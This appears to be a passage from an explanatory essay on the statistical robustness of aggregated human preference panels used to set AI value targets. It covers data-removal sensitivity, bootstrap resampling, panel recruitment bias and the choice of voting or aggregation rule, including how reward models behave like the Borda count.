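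In another of their datasets, 10 of the 1,010 points together reverse the trend. Each hides the effect of the others, which statisticians call *masking*, and the approximation selects a mix of these points and harmless ones. The three A-B-C panelists under instant runoff are similar because removing any one of them does not show what removing all three would do.

A slower alternative is to remove the most influential point, refit the model, and repeat. In the comparison by Huang, Burt and colleagues, this *greedy* procedure found all ten points and passed every test. But it can't undo an early choice. In a five-point example from Konrad and Kuschnig, it first removes the most influential point, although the best set of three doesn't contain that point. Their own algorithm finds the exact set for some regression-type estimates, but not for voting rules in general.

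### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applies the approximation to historical data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, compare the answers of two language models and pick the better one. The site ranks models with a Bradley–Terry fit, like the one used for ordinary reward models.

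Removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003 per cent) changed the top-ranked model. In both votes, a user had preferred a much lower-ranked model's answer to one from a leading version of GPT-4. Such upsets strongly affect a Bradley–Terry fit, and removing these two moved that GPT-4 version from second place to first.

The two prompts were about Python packages and programming projects for a student's CV. A newer model, GPT-5.1, judged the GPT-4 answers clearly better, so these votes may well have been mistakes or idiosyncratic choices. Dismissing an influential vote on political persuasion in this way would be riskier, because a panelist who disagrees with nearly everyone may still sincerely hold her view.

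The leading models' scores were also very close. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed every comparison involving the second-placed model, it took 38 further deletions to displace the top model. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63 further deletions. Random deletions had much less effect than targeted ones. The top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials that each removed a random 1 per cent of votes, or about 575. Even in a ranking that used bootstrap intervals to allow for sampling error, 29 deletions changed which models shared first place.

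The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much steadier. Changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgments, or 2.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that this is likely because MT-bench used expert annotators and questions that distinguish well between models. Their results with AI judges indicate that the human experts can't be the whole explanation, since much of the difference remained: changing the top model required removing 1.7 per cent of judgments from MT-bench and only 0.018 per cent from Chatbot Arena. MT-bench also compared only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would make the top model harder to change on any leaderboard.

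These rankings compare how well models answer and don't involve an agreed value target. But they show that a few judgments can change a verdict even when it is based on a large number of them.

### Removing people, not single answers

The Chatbot Arena test removed single votes, but a researcher testing a value panel should remove all of a panelist's answers together. If a panelist leaves, or the organisers never reach her, the panel loses every answer she would have given. Her answers also reflect the same outlook, so 60 answers from one person provide less information about the public than one answer from each of 60 people.

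Suppose developers store the panel of 21 as 63 pairwise comparisons, three per person, and fit a Bradley–Terry model. Deleting 10 comparisons in which B beat A puts A on top. A and B then have the same number of comparisons with C, but A has won 18 comparisons in total and B has won 17. Those 10 comparisons are 16 per cent of the data, whereas developers would have to remove at least six of the 21 panelists, or 29 per cent, to put A on top. Testing single answers makes the result look more fragile because the search can delete a panelist's preference for B over A and keep her other answers.

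The resulting profile may not resemble any panel that could exist. Suppose a panelist ranks B first, C second and A third, and the search deletes her preference for B over A. The data still contain her preferences for B over C and for C over A, which together imply the deleted preference.

In other datasets, testing single answers can hide fragility. If one enthusiast supplies 200 of 2,000 ratings, a test that removes at most 1 per cent of ratings can never remove all of hers, although she could easily drop out. In MT-bench, 58 annotators supplied the 3,355 human judgments, an average of about 58 each. Removing 92 judgments, fewer than two average annotators contributed, changed the top model. Removing two annotators would not necessarily change it, because their judgments would favour different models. Testing the effect of removing people requires data that link judgments to the people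 who made them.

Removing single answers is still useful for finding misrecorded responses or ambiguous questions. A panelist's answer to one confusing question may be worth rechecking even if nobody doubts her other answers.

### Groups that leave together

A single cause can exclude many people at once. An online survey may exclude people without a good internet connection, and a weekday meeting may exclude shift workers. *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues, 2017) studies a formal version of this problem, in which deleting one voter also deletes a bundle of associated voters. Some versions of the problem are computationally hard even under plurality voting. A researcher with a short list of demographic groups can avoid the difficult search by removing each group in turn.

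The researcher needs to compare the effect of removing a group with that of removing the same number of panelists at random. Suppose four of the 21 panelists are under 30, and two of them rank the options C-B-A and two B-C-A. Removing these four changes the instant-runoff winner from C to A. When four panelists are removed at random, the winner changes in 39 per cent of cases, and A wins in 13 per cent. The winner on this profile is sensitive to removals in general, so the change alone is little evidence that young people decided the outcome. As with the choice of output, the researcher should choose the groups before looking at the results.

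Dropout from real panels is uneven across groups. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 citizens' assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada. These are panels of randomly selected members of the public who meet over several days to discuss policy. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people with the least education and people in less permanent housing dropped out at higher rates. The researchers suspect that people with fewer resources find it harder to cope with an illness, a change of work schedule or a problem with childcare.

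These rates can make a removal test more realistic. The researcher estimates each panelist's chance of dropping out, draws many sets of dropouts from those chances and recomputes the aggregate each time. Suppose every C-B-A panelist on the panel of 21 has a 20 per cent chance of leaving. At least two of the seven will leave 42 per cent of the time, which is enough to give B the instant-runoff win if everyone else stays. With a 5 per cent chance each, this would happen only 4 per cent of the time, even though the worst-case number is still two.

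Organisers often choose alternates in advance to replace dropouts. Assos and colleagues developed a method that estimates dropout probabilities from past assemblies and picks alternates to keep the panel close to its demographic quotas. On real assembly data, it restored representation better than the usual methods and needed fewer alternates. However, replacements who restore the quotas may not hold the same views as the people who left. For example, a panel can have the right number of young people but lose all those who would have ranked C first.

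Removing panelists also can't account for people who dropped out before the vote. Suppose the organisers recruited 23 people and two who would have ranked C-B-A dropped out. With them, C would have beaten A under plurality by 9 first choices to 8. Removing more people from the remaining 21 shows that A's lead is small, but only information about the absentees can show how they would have voted. Organisers should therefore ask for a provisional ranking at recruitment, so that they can later compare the people who left with those who stayed.

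### Close votes and outvoted minorities

Removing a few panelists can reverse the result of a close vote, however carefully the organisers recruited the panel. If one of two options leads by *m* votes, removing *m* + 1 of its supporters puts the other option ahead. This fragility shows that opinion is almost evenly divided, and it does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong.

Removing a small share of a panel can reverse a narrow majority, however large the panel is. In a 51–49 per cent split among 1,000 people, the majority leads by 20, so removing 21 of its members reverses the result. Among 100,000 people, it takes 2,001 removals, which is still about 2 per cent of the panel. Meanwhile, the standard error of the majority's share, a measure of its sampling variation, falls from 1.6 percentage points to 0.16. The larger panel therefore gives strong evidence that a majority exists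 in the population it represents, but that majority is still small.

Broderick and colleagues express the general pattern as a ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the change needed to overturn the conclusion, and the noise reflects how much the individual data points vary in their influence. In the 51–49 example, the signal is 0.01 and the noise about 0.5, so the ratio is 0.02 for a panel of any size. Under their approximation, removing a fraction α of the data can't overturn a result if this ratio is above √(α(1 − α)), which is about 0.1 for α = 1 per cent. Below that level, whether the result is fragile depends on how influence is spread across the data points.

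Their best-known example, a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, shows why the size of the original estimate matters. Removing one household changed the estimated effect on business profit from negative to positive, but the original estimate was a loss of $4.55 per fortnight with a standard error of $5.88, so it was already compatible with no effect. The more worrying result is that removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain. The researchers advise against discarding fragile results and recommend treating them as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations.

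When removing one or a few panelists changes the result, it also matters whether the cause is a narrow margin or one person's unusual weight. Under plurality, nobody has more than one vote, but averaging ratings from −10 to 10 gives extreme raters more influence. For example, 20 panelists' ratings of a principle might add up to −8 while the last panelist gives it 10. The average is then slightly positive, but without her it is −0.4. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether the most influential data points have more influence than expected by chance. Such a test can distinguish an extreme rater's influence from the effect of a close result, but it can't show whether her strong feeling should count.

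Stability under group removal also needs careful interpretation. Under plurality, A still wins if we remove all seven C-B-A panelists or all six who rank B first. A also wins if we remove all 13, because only A's supporters remain. Removing people who voted against the winner will often leave the winner in place, so this stability is not evidence that the verdict suits them.

Suppose 80 panelists support one set of five principles and 20 support a different set of five. If a developer adopts the five principles with the most support, all five come from the majority's set. Removing the minority changes nothing, so the result looks robust. A proportional rule would give the minority one of the five places. Removing the minority would then replace its principle with one of the majority's, and the result would look less stable because the minority had some influence on it.

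To interpret the result of removing a group, the researcher should therefore also compute the group's own verdict. If it matches the panel's, removing the group may change nothing because its members agree with everyone else. If the group wants something different and removing it doesn't change the aggregate, the other panelists outvoted it. That may be acceptable when the group wants an assistant to deceive people, and troubling when it wants protection from deception. The removal test gives the same result in both cases, so the developer has to defend the minority's lack of influence on other grounds.

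## Resampling the panel

Worst-case removal searches for the most damaging absences, which chance would rarely produce. Developers also need to know how much a verdict depends on ordinary luck in recruitment. The bootstrap uses the existing panel to estimate how likely the assistant would have been to end up with the same instruction if the organisers had recruited 21 other people from the same population.

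The method treats the panel as representative of the population. The researcher draws 21 rankings at random from the original 21, putting each one back before drawing the next, to form a new panel. She computes the aggregate for this resampled panel, repeats the process, say, 10,000 times, and records the percentage of resampled panels in which each option wins. With that many repeats, chance variation in the draws shifts these percentages by only about one point.

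A vote between two options doesn't even need a simulation. On the panel of 21, C beats A by 11 to 10, so each draw favours C with probability 11/21, and the binomial formula gives the chance that C gets at least 11 votes out of 21. C beats A in 59 per cent of resampled panels, B beats A in 87 per cent, and B beats C in 94 per cent. The same kind of calculation shows how often each option wins under the four aggregation rules:

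| Rule | A wins (%) | B wins (%) | C wins (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 45 | 15 | 27 | 12 |
| Instant runoff | 25 | 38 | 28 | 9 |
| Borda | 4 | 90 | 3 | 3 |
| Pairwise majority | 13 | 81 | 6 | 0 |

(For instant runoff, the last column counts ties for elimination that decide the winner.)

A won the original plurality vote, but it wins outright in fewer than half of the resampled panels. The instant-runoff result is even less stable, since C won on the original panel but B wins more often in the resampled ones. B was eliminated first on the original panel by a single vote. In many resampled panels it survives that round, and it then wins unless A or C has a majority of first choices.

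B's win depends less on chance under Borda than under pairwise majority, although the minimum number of panelists who must be removed to replace B is the same under both. The bootstrap and worst-case removal can also give opposite results. If 100,000 people split 51–49 per cent, the bootstrap would almost never reverse the result, but removing about 2 per cent of the panel, chosen from the majority, can reverse it.

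The 59 per cent figure is how often a panel of 21 would favour C over A if the public split exactly as this panel did. It is not the probability that most of the public prefers C to A. Panels drawn from an evenly divided public will often lean one way by chance, and the bootstrap treats that lean as the public's actual split. About one large panel in ten from such a public would have a winner that keeps its lead in at least 95 per cent of resamples.

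### Larger panels and even splits

If 210 people split in the same proportions, B beats A in more than 99.9 per cent of resampled panels, but C beats A in only 73 per cent. With 2,100 people, C beats A in about 98 per cent. So a larger panel can establish a 52–48 majority, but this takes far more people than establishing B's lead.

If the public is split exactly evenly between A and C, a new panel is as likely to favour one as the other, whether it has 20 members or 20,000. The instability then accurately reflects a divided public, and recruiting more people to find a clear winner would waste money. In the persuasion case, the developer may not need to rank A and C, because B beats both.

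Real deliberative panels, such as citizens' assemblies, are usually small. Democracy researchers call these panels *minipublics*. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, report that the median minipublic in an OECD database has 40 participants. If 60 per cent of the public favours a policy, the share among 40 randomly drawn people will usually fall between 45 and 75 per cent. Such a panel would fail to show a majority in favour about 13 per cent of the time. Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes more than 370 people.

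### How large a panel the theory requires

These margins apply to single yes-or-no questions. In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) ask how large a panel chosen by lot (sortition) must be for its decision to be nearly as good for the whole population as the best possible one. Their model draws the panel uniformly at random, so everyone is equally likely to serve, and assumes that nobody refuses.

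A panel is ε-representative for a characteristic measured from 0 to 1, such as how much each person would dislike a given policy, if the *Wasserstein distance* between the panel's distribution and the population's is at most ε. This distance is the smallest average shift in people's scores that would turn one distribution into the other. The panel size needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many people. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of characteristics, and it doesn't depend on the size of the population.

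Brustle and colleagues apply this to dividing a budget among *m* projects, assuming that a small change in the budget changes each person's dissatisfaction only slightly. If the panel picks the division that is best for its own members, a panel of order

(m / ε²) × log(1/ε)

keeps the population's expected average dissatisfaction within ε of the minimum. They also prove that no method of deciding can manage in general with fewer than order m/ε² people, so the bound is close to the best possible. However, these results leave out constant factors and don't give a headcount. A panel of nearly the same order also preserves a kind of fairness to minorities: if no group of panelists could use its proportional share of the budget to make all its members better off, then approximately the same holds for groups in the population.

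One of their results does give a number. Imagine that each person's ideal outcome is a point in some space, and the panel picks the available point with the smallest total distance to its members. Let D be the average distance between people in the population and the point that is best for them overall. For any T greater than 2, the panel's choice lies within T × D of that best point with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the panel has

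k = 2 log(1/δ) / log(T² / (4(T − 1)))

members. With δ = 5 per cent and T = 4, k is 21. With T = 3, it is 51.

The guarantee for a panel of 21 rules out none of the options on a question as divisive as the persuasion example. If A, B and C are one unit apart on a line, each person is at her first choice, and the population is divided like the panel, then B is the best point, with an average distance of 15/21, or 0.71. Four times that is 2.86, which is more than the length of the line, so the guarantee allows any of the three options. No value of T helps, because T must exceed 2, which allows a distance of more than 1.4, and A and C are each only 1 unit from B. The bootstrap table is more useful here because B is also the pairwise majority winner, and the table shows that about 19 per cent of panels would choose A or C instead.

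### Panelists who have talked to each other

The bootstrap also assumes that panelists reached their judgments independently. People who fill in an online survey alone more or less do, but members of a citizens' assembly hear the same speakers and argue with each other. One persuasive member may win over her whole table. A second assembly would have different persuasive members, and resampling individuals can't measure how much the result depends on them. The researcher has to resample whole discussion groups.

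The loss of information can be large. If *n* panelists deliberate in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between the final judgments of two people in the same group, the panel is worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent people. This is the *effective sample size*. With 36 people in two groups of 18 and a correlation of just 0.1, it is 36 / 2.7, or about 13. On an evenly divided question, the margin of error rises from 16 percentage points to 27.

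Adding members to the same two groups helps little, because at this correlation the effective sample size of two groups can never exceed 20 independent people, however large the groups are. Splitting the original 36 people into six groups of six raises the effective sample size to 24.

The effective sample size falls when groups move in different directions for reasons peculiar to each group. If every group hears the same evidence and moves the same way, the groups don't differ from each other, so the correlation *r* can be zero even if many people changed their minds.

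A researcher with two groups can't estimate *r* well, and resampling them is hardly worthwhile, because each resample contains either both groups or one of them twice. With only one group, every resample is identical to the original panel, so the result looks perfectly stable only because there is no second group.

In a related argument, Spada and Peixoto distinguish between how well a panel's opinions match the public's before discussion and how well its final decision matches what the public would decide after a similar process. An ordinary survey calculation covers only the first. For the second, they propose recruiting one large representative sample, randomly dividing it into several separate groups and combining the results. They knew of no organisers who had done this. Combining results is fairly easy if all the groups rank the same options, as in the persuasion example, but much harder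 if each group writes its own principles.

If organisers can afford only one group, the researcher can still bootstrap the provisional rankings collected at recruitment, but this measures the stability of opinions people held before the discussion.

### When the same people answer many questions

As in removal tests, the researcher should keep each person's answers together, because they reflect the same outlook. If she resamples answers separately, she will underestimate how much the aggregate varies.

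In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on existing datasets of human ratings. They simulated two AI models whose answers came from the same pool of human ratings, then randomised a share of one model's answers to make it worse. A reliable comparison should detect which model is worse. They assessed the comparison with a *p-value*, roughly the probability of seeing such a large difference if the models were equally good.

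In one dataset, 123 raters all judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers compared two models by how often each matched the raters' most common answer, after randomising 30 per cent of the worse model's answers. With 5,000 ratings, resampling raters together with all their answers gave a p-value of 0.045. Resampling ratings separately for each conversation gave 0.019, which makes the same data look more conclusive. When they randomised only 20 per cent, the difference was significant with 25,000 ratings if ratings were resampled separately, but not even with 50,000 if each rater's answers were kept together.

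The dataset on toxic comments was structured differently, with each set of raters judging a batch of 20 comments. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for the same comparison from 500 to 2,500. The size of the correction depends on the data and the measure, but its direction was the same throughout.

### More questions or more people

A developer with a fixed budget can ask more people about each request only by covering fewer requests. In *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, Pandita and Homan (2026) summarise simulations on five datasets and conclude that the best balance between people and requests depends more on what the developer measures than on the dataset.

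On the chatbot safety conversations, comparing models by the most common human answer took 1,000 ratings, and the best design used one rater per conversation. Comparing them by the full distribution of answers took 500 ratings in total, with 80 raters per conversation. On the toxic comments, comparing by the most common answer took 2,500 ratings with one rater per comment, while comparing by the distribution took 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per comment. Pandita and Homan recommend more than 10 raters per item when the distribution matters. It matters for value targets because an 11–10 split and a unanimous vote can have the same winner.

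These totals may be too low for a value panel. Five hundred ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. That is enough in a simulation that makes one model worse throughout, but a real assistant may go wrong only on certain topics, which six conversations could easily miss. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also reports a much wider range of minimum sufficient totals, from 200 to 10,000 ratings across seven datasets, for a measure based on average ratings. The best design used 50 or 100 raters per item in six of the datasets and a single rater per item in the seventh.

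*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) tested how much data a stable ranking needs, using people's choices between speech systems in Indian languages. The ranking came close to the full-dataset ranking (a rank correlation of at least 0.95) with about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven. With 200 raters, adding more sentences mostly narrowed the uncertainty in the scores and did little to stabilize the order. A developer who needs only a ranking can therefore stop collecting data earlier than one who trains a reward model on the size of the gaps between scores.

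### Drawing fewer annotators

Some researchers draw smaller panels without replacement instead of using the bootstrap. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) defines a ranking's stability as the average *Kendall tau correlation* between the ranking from all annotators and the rankings from many random subsets of a fixed size. Without ties, this correlation is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the two rankings place in opposite order, so 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

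A stability score depends heavily on the size of the subset, so it means little unless the researcher also reports how many people she left out. Results from a random half of the panel vary about as much around the full result as those from a bootstrap panel, but results from a random 90 per cent vary only a third as much. Random removals of 1 per cent, as in the Chatbot Arena test, produce only about a tenth of the variation of a new sample.

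STABLEVAL is also the name of a scoring method that Bonagiri and colleagues designed to produce steadier rankings than majority vote. It assumes that every AI answer has a hidden correct rating, and it estimates how often each annotator gives each possible rating when another one is correct. It then uses these error patterns to calculate the probability that each rating is correct, and scores the answer by its expected rating. Annotators whose ratings look unreliable have less influence.

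The researchers compared the two methods on four datasets. They report how much each system's rank varied between subsets, as a standard deviation in places:

| Dataset | Annotators | Systems ranked | Unanimous items | Majority vote | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (answer quality) | 65 | 6 | 17% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| ConvAbuse (abusive conversations) | 8 | 2 | 78% | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 169 | 2 | 66% | 0 | 0 |
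| MSLR (medical summaries) | 2 | 6 | 69% | 0.50 | 0.59 |

STABLEVAL helped on MT-Bench, where annotators disagreed most, and did slightly worse on MSLR, which has only two annotators and 78 ratings. The two perfect results are weak evidence about either method because each dataset had only one pair of systems to rank, and their scores were far apart. In simulations with five ratings per item, the average correlation rose only from 0.988 to 0.991.

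Assuming a hidden correct rating makes more sense for the accuracy of summaries than for political persuasion, where the method could make the aggregate more stable by discounting a sincere minority. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models could obscure genuine minority perspectives, and that stable rankings can still be unfair or biased.

### People who never joined

Resampling draws only from the people on the panel, so it reproduces any bias in who joined. Suppose the public is evenly divided between A and C, but 5 per cent of C's supporters accept an invitation to the panel and only 4 per cent of A's do. C's supporters then make up about 56 per cent of those who accept. In a typical panel of 1,000 drawn from them, C would beat A in more than 99.9 per cent of resamples, even though the public favours neither.

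Acceptance rates in real minipublics are low enough that such a bias could be large. In the 343 cases with usable figures in the OECD database, Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4 per cent, and nine in ten cases were below 11 per cent. The figures aren't fully comparable, because acceptance can be counted in different ways. The organisers of a 2017 British citizens' assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the recruitment pool, so the rate could be 55 or 23 per cent depending on which group is counted.

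A low acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that a panel is biased. If people refuse for reasons unrelated to their opinions, those who accept still resemble the public. Spada and Peixoto cite a 2017 study by Vincent Jacquet which suggests that at least some refusals are related to opinions. His interviewees' reasons for refusing included scheduling conflicts, dislike of public meetings, alienation from politics and doubts that the panel would have any effect. People who distrust institutions may well also have different views on what a chatbot should write about politics, but how much this changes a panel's verdict is unknown.

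When most people refuse to join a panel, overall support for an option depends mainly on their views. If 4 per cent of those invited join and 60 per cent of them favour an option, they contribute only 2.4 percentage points to its support among everyone invited. The option has a majority overall only if at least 49.6 per cent of the other people favour it too. The researcher can't tell from the panel whether they do without assuming that they resemble the people who joined.

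*Reweighting* can correct part of the problem by giving more weight to answers from groups that the panel underrepresents. Suppose half the public is under 40, but a panel of 100 has only 30 members under 40. Of these, 21 prefer C to A, as do 28 of the 70 older members. C's unweighted share is 49 per cent. Giving each age group half the total weight raises it to 55 per cent, because 70 per cent of the younger members and 40 per cent of the older members prefer C.

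The corrected figure is right if the younger members are typical of younger people in general. But if younger supporters of C were especially keen to join, and only half of all younger people prefer C, then the public's true share is 45 per cent. Reweighting would then have increased the overestimate from 4 points to 10. Organisers can easily adjust for age because they know its distribution in the population. They rarely know the distribution of political trust or willingness to volunteer, which may matter more.

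Reweighting also makes the result noisier, because some panelists count more than others. The 100 panelists in this example provide about as much information as 84 equally weighted ones. A researcher who uses weights should recalculate them for every resampled panel, so that the bootstrap includes this extra variation.

Organisers can instead set quotas in advance, in which case the researcher should resample within each quota group. Quotas prevent extreme outcomes, such as a panel of only men, but a small panel can't meet many quotas at once. Spada and Peixoto calculate that covering every combination of four characteristics with five categories each, plus two genders, takes at least 1,250 people. Each combination would then have a single representative, who would still have chosen to join.

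Reweighting has another drawback for panels that deliberate. A survey researcher can count one person's answer twice, but members of an assembly expect their votes to count equally, and Spada and Peixoto point out that weighting those votes would change what people consider a legitimate decision. Weights added after the discussion also cannot recreate arguments that nobody made. If the people who would have defended C stayed at home, their absence may have changed how the others voted.

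## Changing the aggregation rule

Resampling shows how much a verdict depends on who happened to be on the panel, but it keeps the aggregation rule fixed. On the panel of 21, the verdict changes with the rule. A wins under plurality, C under instant runoff, and B under the Borda count and pairwise majority.

Recruiting more people would not resolve the disagreement between the rules. If 210 people split in the same proportions, A leads on first choices with 80 to C's 70 and B's 60, C beats A in the runoff by 110 to 100, and B wins the Borda count with 270 points to 180 for each of the others. With 2,100 people, each rule would return its original winner in about 98 per cent or more of bootstrap resamples. A researcher who tried only one rule would therefore find strong evidence of stability, whichever rule she chose.

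### What each rule ignores

The rules disagree because each uses only part of the panelists' rankings. Plurality counts only first places, so it makes no difference that 11 people rank A last. Instant runoff counts a panelist's second choice only after their first choice is eliminated. This happens only for the six people who rank B first, so the other 15 people's second-place rankings of B are never counted.

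The Borda count uses every position, but it assumes that the step from first place to second is worth as much as the step from second to third. Pairwise majority uses only the direction of each preference, so someone who ranks A first and C last counts no more in the contest between them than someone who ranks A just above C. All four rules reduce to a simple majority vote when there are only two options, so they can disagree only when there are three or more.

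Plurality and Borda both belong to a family called *positional scoring rules*. With three options, such a rule gives 1 point for first place, 0 for last and some value *s* between 0 and 1 for second. On the panel of 21, the scores are

A = 8 + 2*s*, B = 6 + 15*s*, C = 7 + 4*s*

Plurality sets *s* to 0 and Borda sets it to ½. A third rule, *veto*, sets it to 1, which ranks the options by how few people put them last. A wins if *s* is below 2/13, or about 0.15, and B wins for every higher value. Choosing between plurality and Borda therefore means deciding how much credit an option deserves for being many people's second choice, and developers can debate that without mentioning A or B.

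### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed, in work first published in 1951, that no rule avoids every such objection. His theorem concerns rules that turn every possible profile of rankings over three or more options into one collective ranking, with ties allowed. For a finite panel of at least two people, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- If every panelist ranks *x* above *y*, the collective ranking does too.
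- The collective order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each panelist orders *x* and *y*, and not on where she places anything else.
- There is no dictator, meaning a panelist whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

The Borda count violates the second condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If the two B-A-C panelists switch their rankings to A-B-C, A rises from 18 points to 20 and moves ahead of C, which also has 18. This happens even though no panelist has changed her order of A and C.

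Pairwise majority meets this condition but doesn't always produce a ranking. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The panel of 21 can't produce such a cycle, because B lies between the other two options and nobody ranks it last. The theorem implies that a developer who wants a rule for all profiles has to give up at least one of the conditions, but not that the rules will disagree on a particular profile or that any of them will fail on it.

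### Comparing admissible rules

A researcher can measure how much a verdict depends on the aggregation rule by applying several rules to the same judgments. She first sets the requirements a rule must meet. At a minimum, it should treat all panelists alike, which excludes a casting vote for the chair, and treat all options alike, which excludes keeping the current policy unless two thirds vote to change it. Then, before looking at the data, she lists the rules she will apply. She runs them all and reports which parts of the result are the same under every rule.

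| Rule | Collective ranking on the panel of 21 |
|---|---|
| Plurality | A, C, B |
| Instant runoff (last to drop out ranks highest) | C, A, B |
| Borda | B, then A and C tied |
| Pairwise majority | B, C, A |
| Veto | B, C, A |

For every pair, at least two of these five rules give different orders. The researcher should report that the rankings don't support a verdict without an argument about which rule suits the decision.

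B wins under three of the five rules, but that majority doesn't justify declaring B the winner, because the count depends on which rules are listed. Adding three positional rules with *s* at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, all of which treat people and options equally, would give A four wins out of eight. Nobody has a complete or representative list of reasonable rules from which to take a majority.

Further requirements can shorten the list. A developer might require that any option that beats every other in pairwise contests wins, which excludes plurality, instant runoff, Borda and veto. Or she might require that nobody ever gets a worse result by taking part, which excludes instant runoff. These requirements also express values, and people don't judge them impartially. Berker and colleagues cite studies in which voters often preferred the rule that helped their favourite candidate. For Berker and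 colleagues, a formal procedure for choosing a rule is partly a way to stop powerful people from changing the rules for their own benefit.

If three of the A-B-C panelists had ranked B first and A second, all five rules would have elected B. The researcher could then have reported that the winner didn't depend on which of the five was used. Such agreement is useful, but it can't correct for a biased sample or a confusing question, because every rule uses the same rankings.

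### Ratings and strength of feeling

Ratings contain more information than rankings, but the researcher still has to choose how to aggregate them. Suppose the 21 panelists also rate each option from 0 to 10, and those who rank the options the same way give them the same ratings.

| Panelists | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 who rank A-B-C | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 who rank C-B-A | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 who rank B-A-C | 7 | 8 | 0 |
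| 4 who rank B-C-A | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| **Mean** | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| **Median** | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| **Minimum** | 4 | 5 | 0 |

A has the highest mean, C has the highest median, and B has the highest minimum. Someone who wants the greatest total satisfaction would choose the mean. Someone who wants to protect whoever likes the result least would choose the minimum, and someone who doesn't want a few extreme ratings to decide the result would choose the median.

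Each of these measures assumes that people's ratings are comparable, but in different ways. The mean needs a one-point difference to stand for the same strength of feeling in everyone. People's scales can start at different places, because adding 2 points to all of one person's ratings would raise every option's mean equally. The minimum does depend on where each person's scale starts, since it has to make sense to say that one person's 4 is worse than another's 5, but it doesn't need the steps to be equal. Squaring every rating would preserve the order of the minimums, and of the medians on a panel with an odd number of members, but could change the order of the means.

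In the example, A's supporters use the whole scale while C's stay between 4 and 8. A's supporters may care more, or they may just use extreme numbers more freely. One common adjustment stretches each person's ratings so that her lowest becomes 0 and her highest 10. The means are then 4.6 for A, 5.6 for B and 4.8 for C, so B wins instead of A. Stretching is no more neutral than leaving the ratings alone, because it gives someone who finds all three options tolerable as much influence as someone who finds one appalling. If the two versions produce different winners, the verdict depends on an assumption about strength of feeling that can't be tested with the ratings.

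Comparability also allows ratings to escape Arrow's theorem. The mean meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for ratings, but it does so by treating one person's points as interchangeable with another's.

### The rule inside preference training

Developers who train an ordinary reward model have in effect already chosen an aggregation rule, because the model's scores rank answers as the Borda count does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for feedback with *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's feedback but isn't given to the model as input. An annotator's identity is hidden context if developers pool everyone's comparisons anonymously. The criterion an annotator applied is also hidden context if developers mix comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness.

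Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The reward model therefore scores this information below the alternative, even if the few who need it gain far more than the others lose. The researchers show that a model fitted to people's numerical ratings by least squares would instead learn the mean benefit, which assumes that a unit of benefit is worth the same to everyone. They also propose training reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where there may be hidden disagreement.

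They warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport under a Borda-like rule, typically by placing a strong rival last. This would backfire on the panel of 21 if five of A's eight supporters moved B to last place. B would fall to 22 points and C would rise to 23, so C, the option those supporters like least, would win.

The match with Borda also depends on how developers collect the data. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all pairs of answers. If the 21 panelists compare only A with C and B with C, a Bradley–Terry fit puts C above A, because C beats A 11 to 10. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the fit puts A above C, because A wins 8 of 21 comparisons against B and C wins only 7. The order of A and C therefore depends on which pairs the panelists compare, even though their preferences stay the same.

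Another assumption is that the model can give each answer any score. In practice, a reward model computes scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and examines whether the resulting ranking satisfies two standard requirements, or *axioms*. *Pareto optimality*, Arrow's first condition, requires the collective ranking to preserve any unanimous preference. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists.

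With unrestricted scores, the Bradley–Terry model meets the first requirement but fails the second. For example, the majority ranking on the panel of 21 is B-C-A, but the fitted scores tie A and C. When the scores are weighted sums of features, the model can fail both requirements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the proof, which covers a broad class of training objectives. The proof uses two answers with almost identical features, one of which everybody prefers. Because the features barely differ, ranking this pair wrongly barely increases the training loss, so training may produce weights that do so if they fit the other comparisons better.

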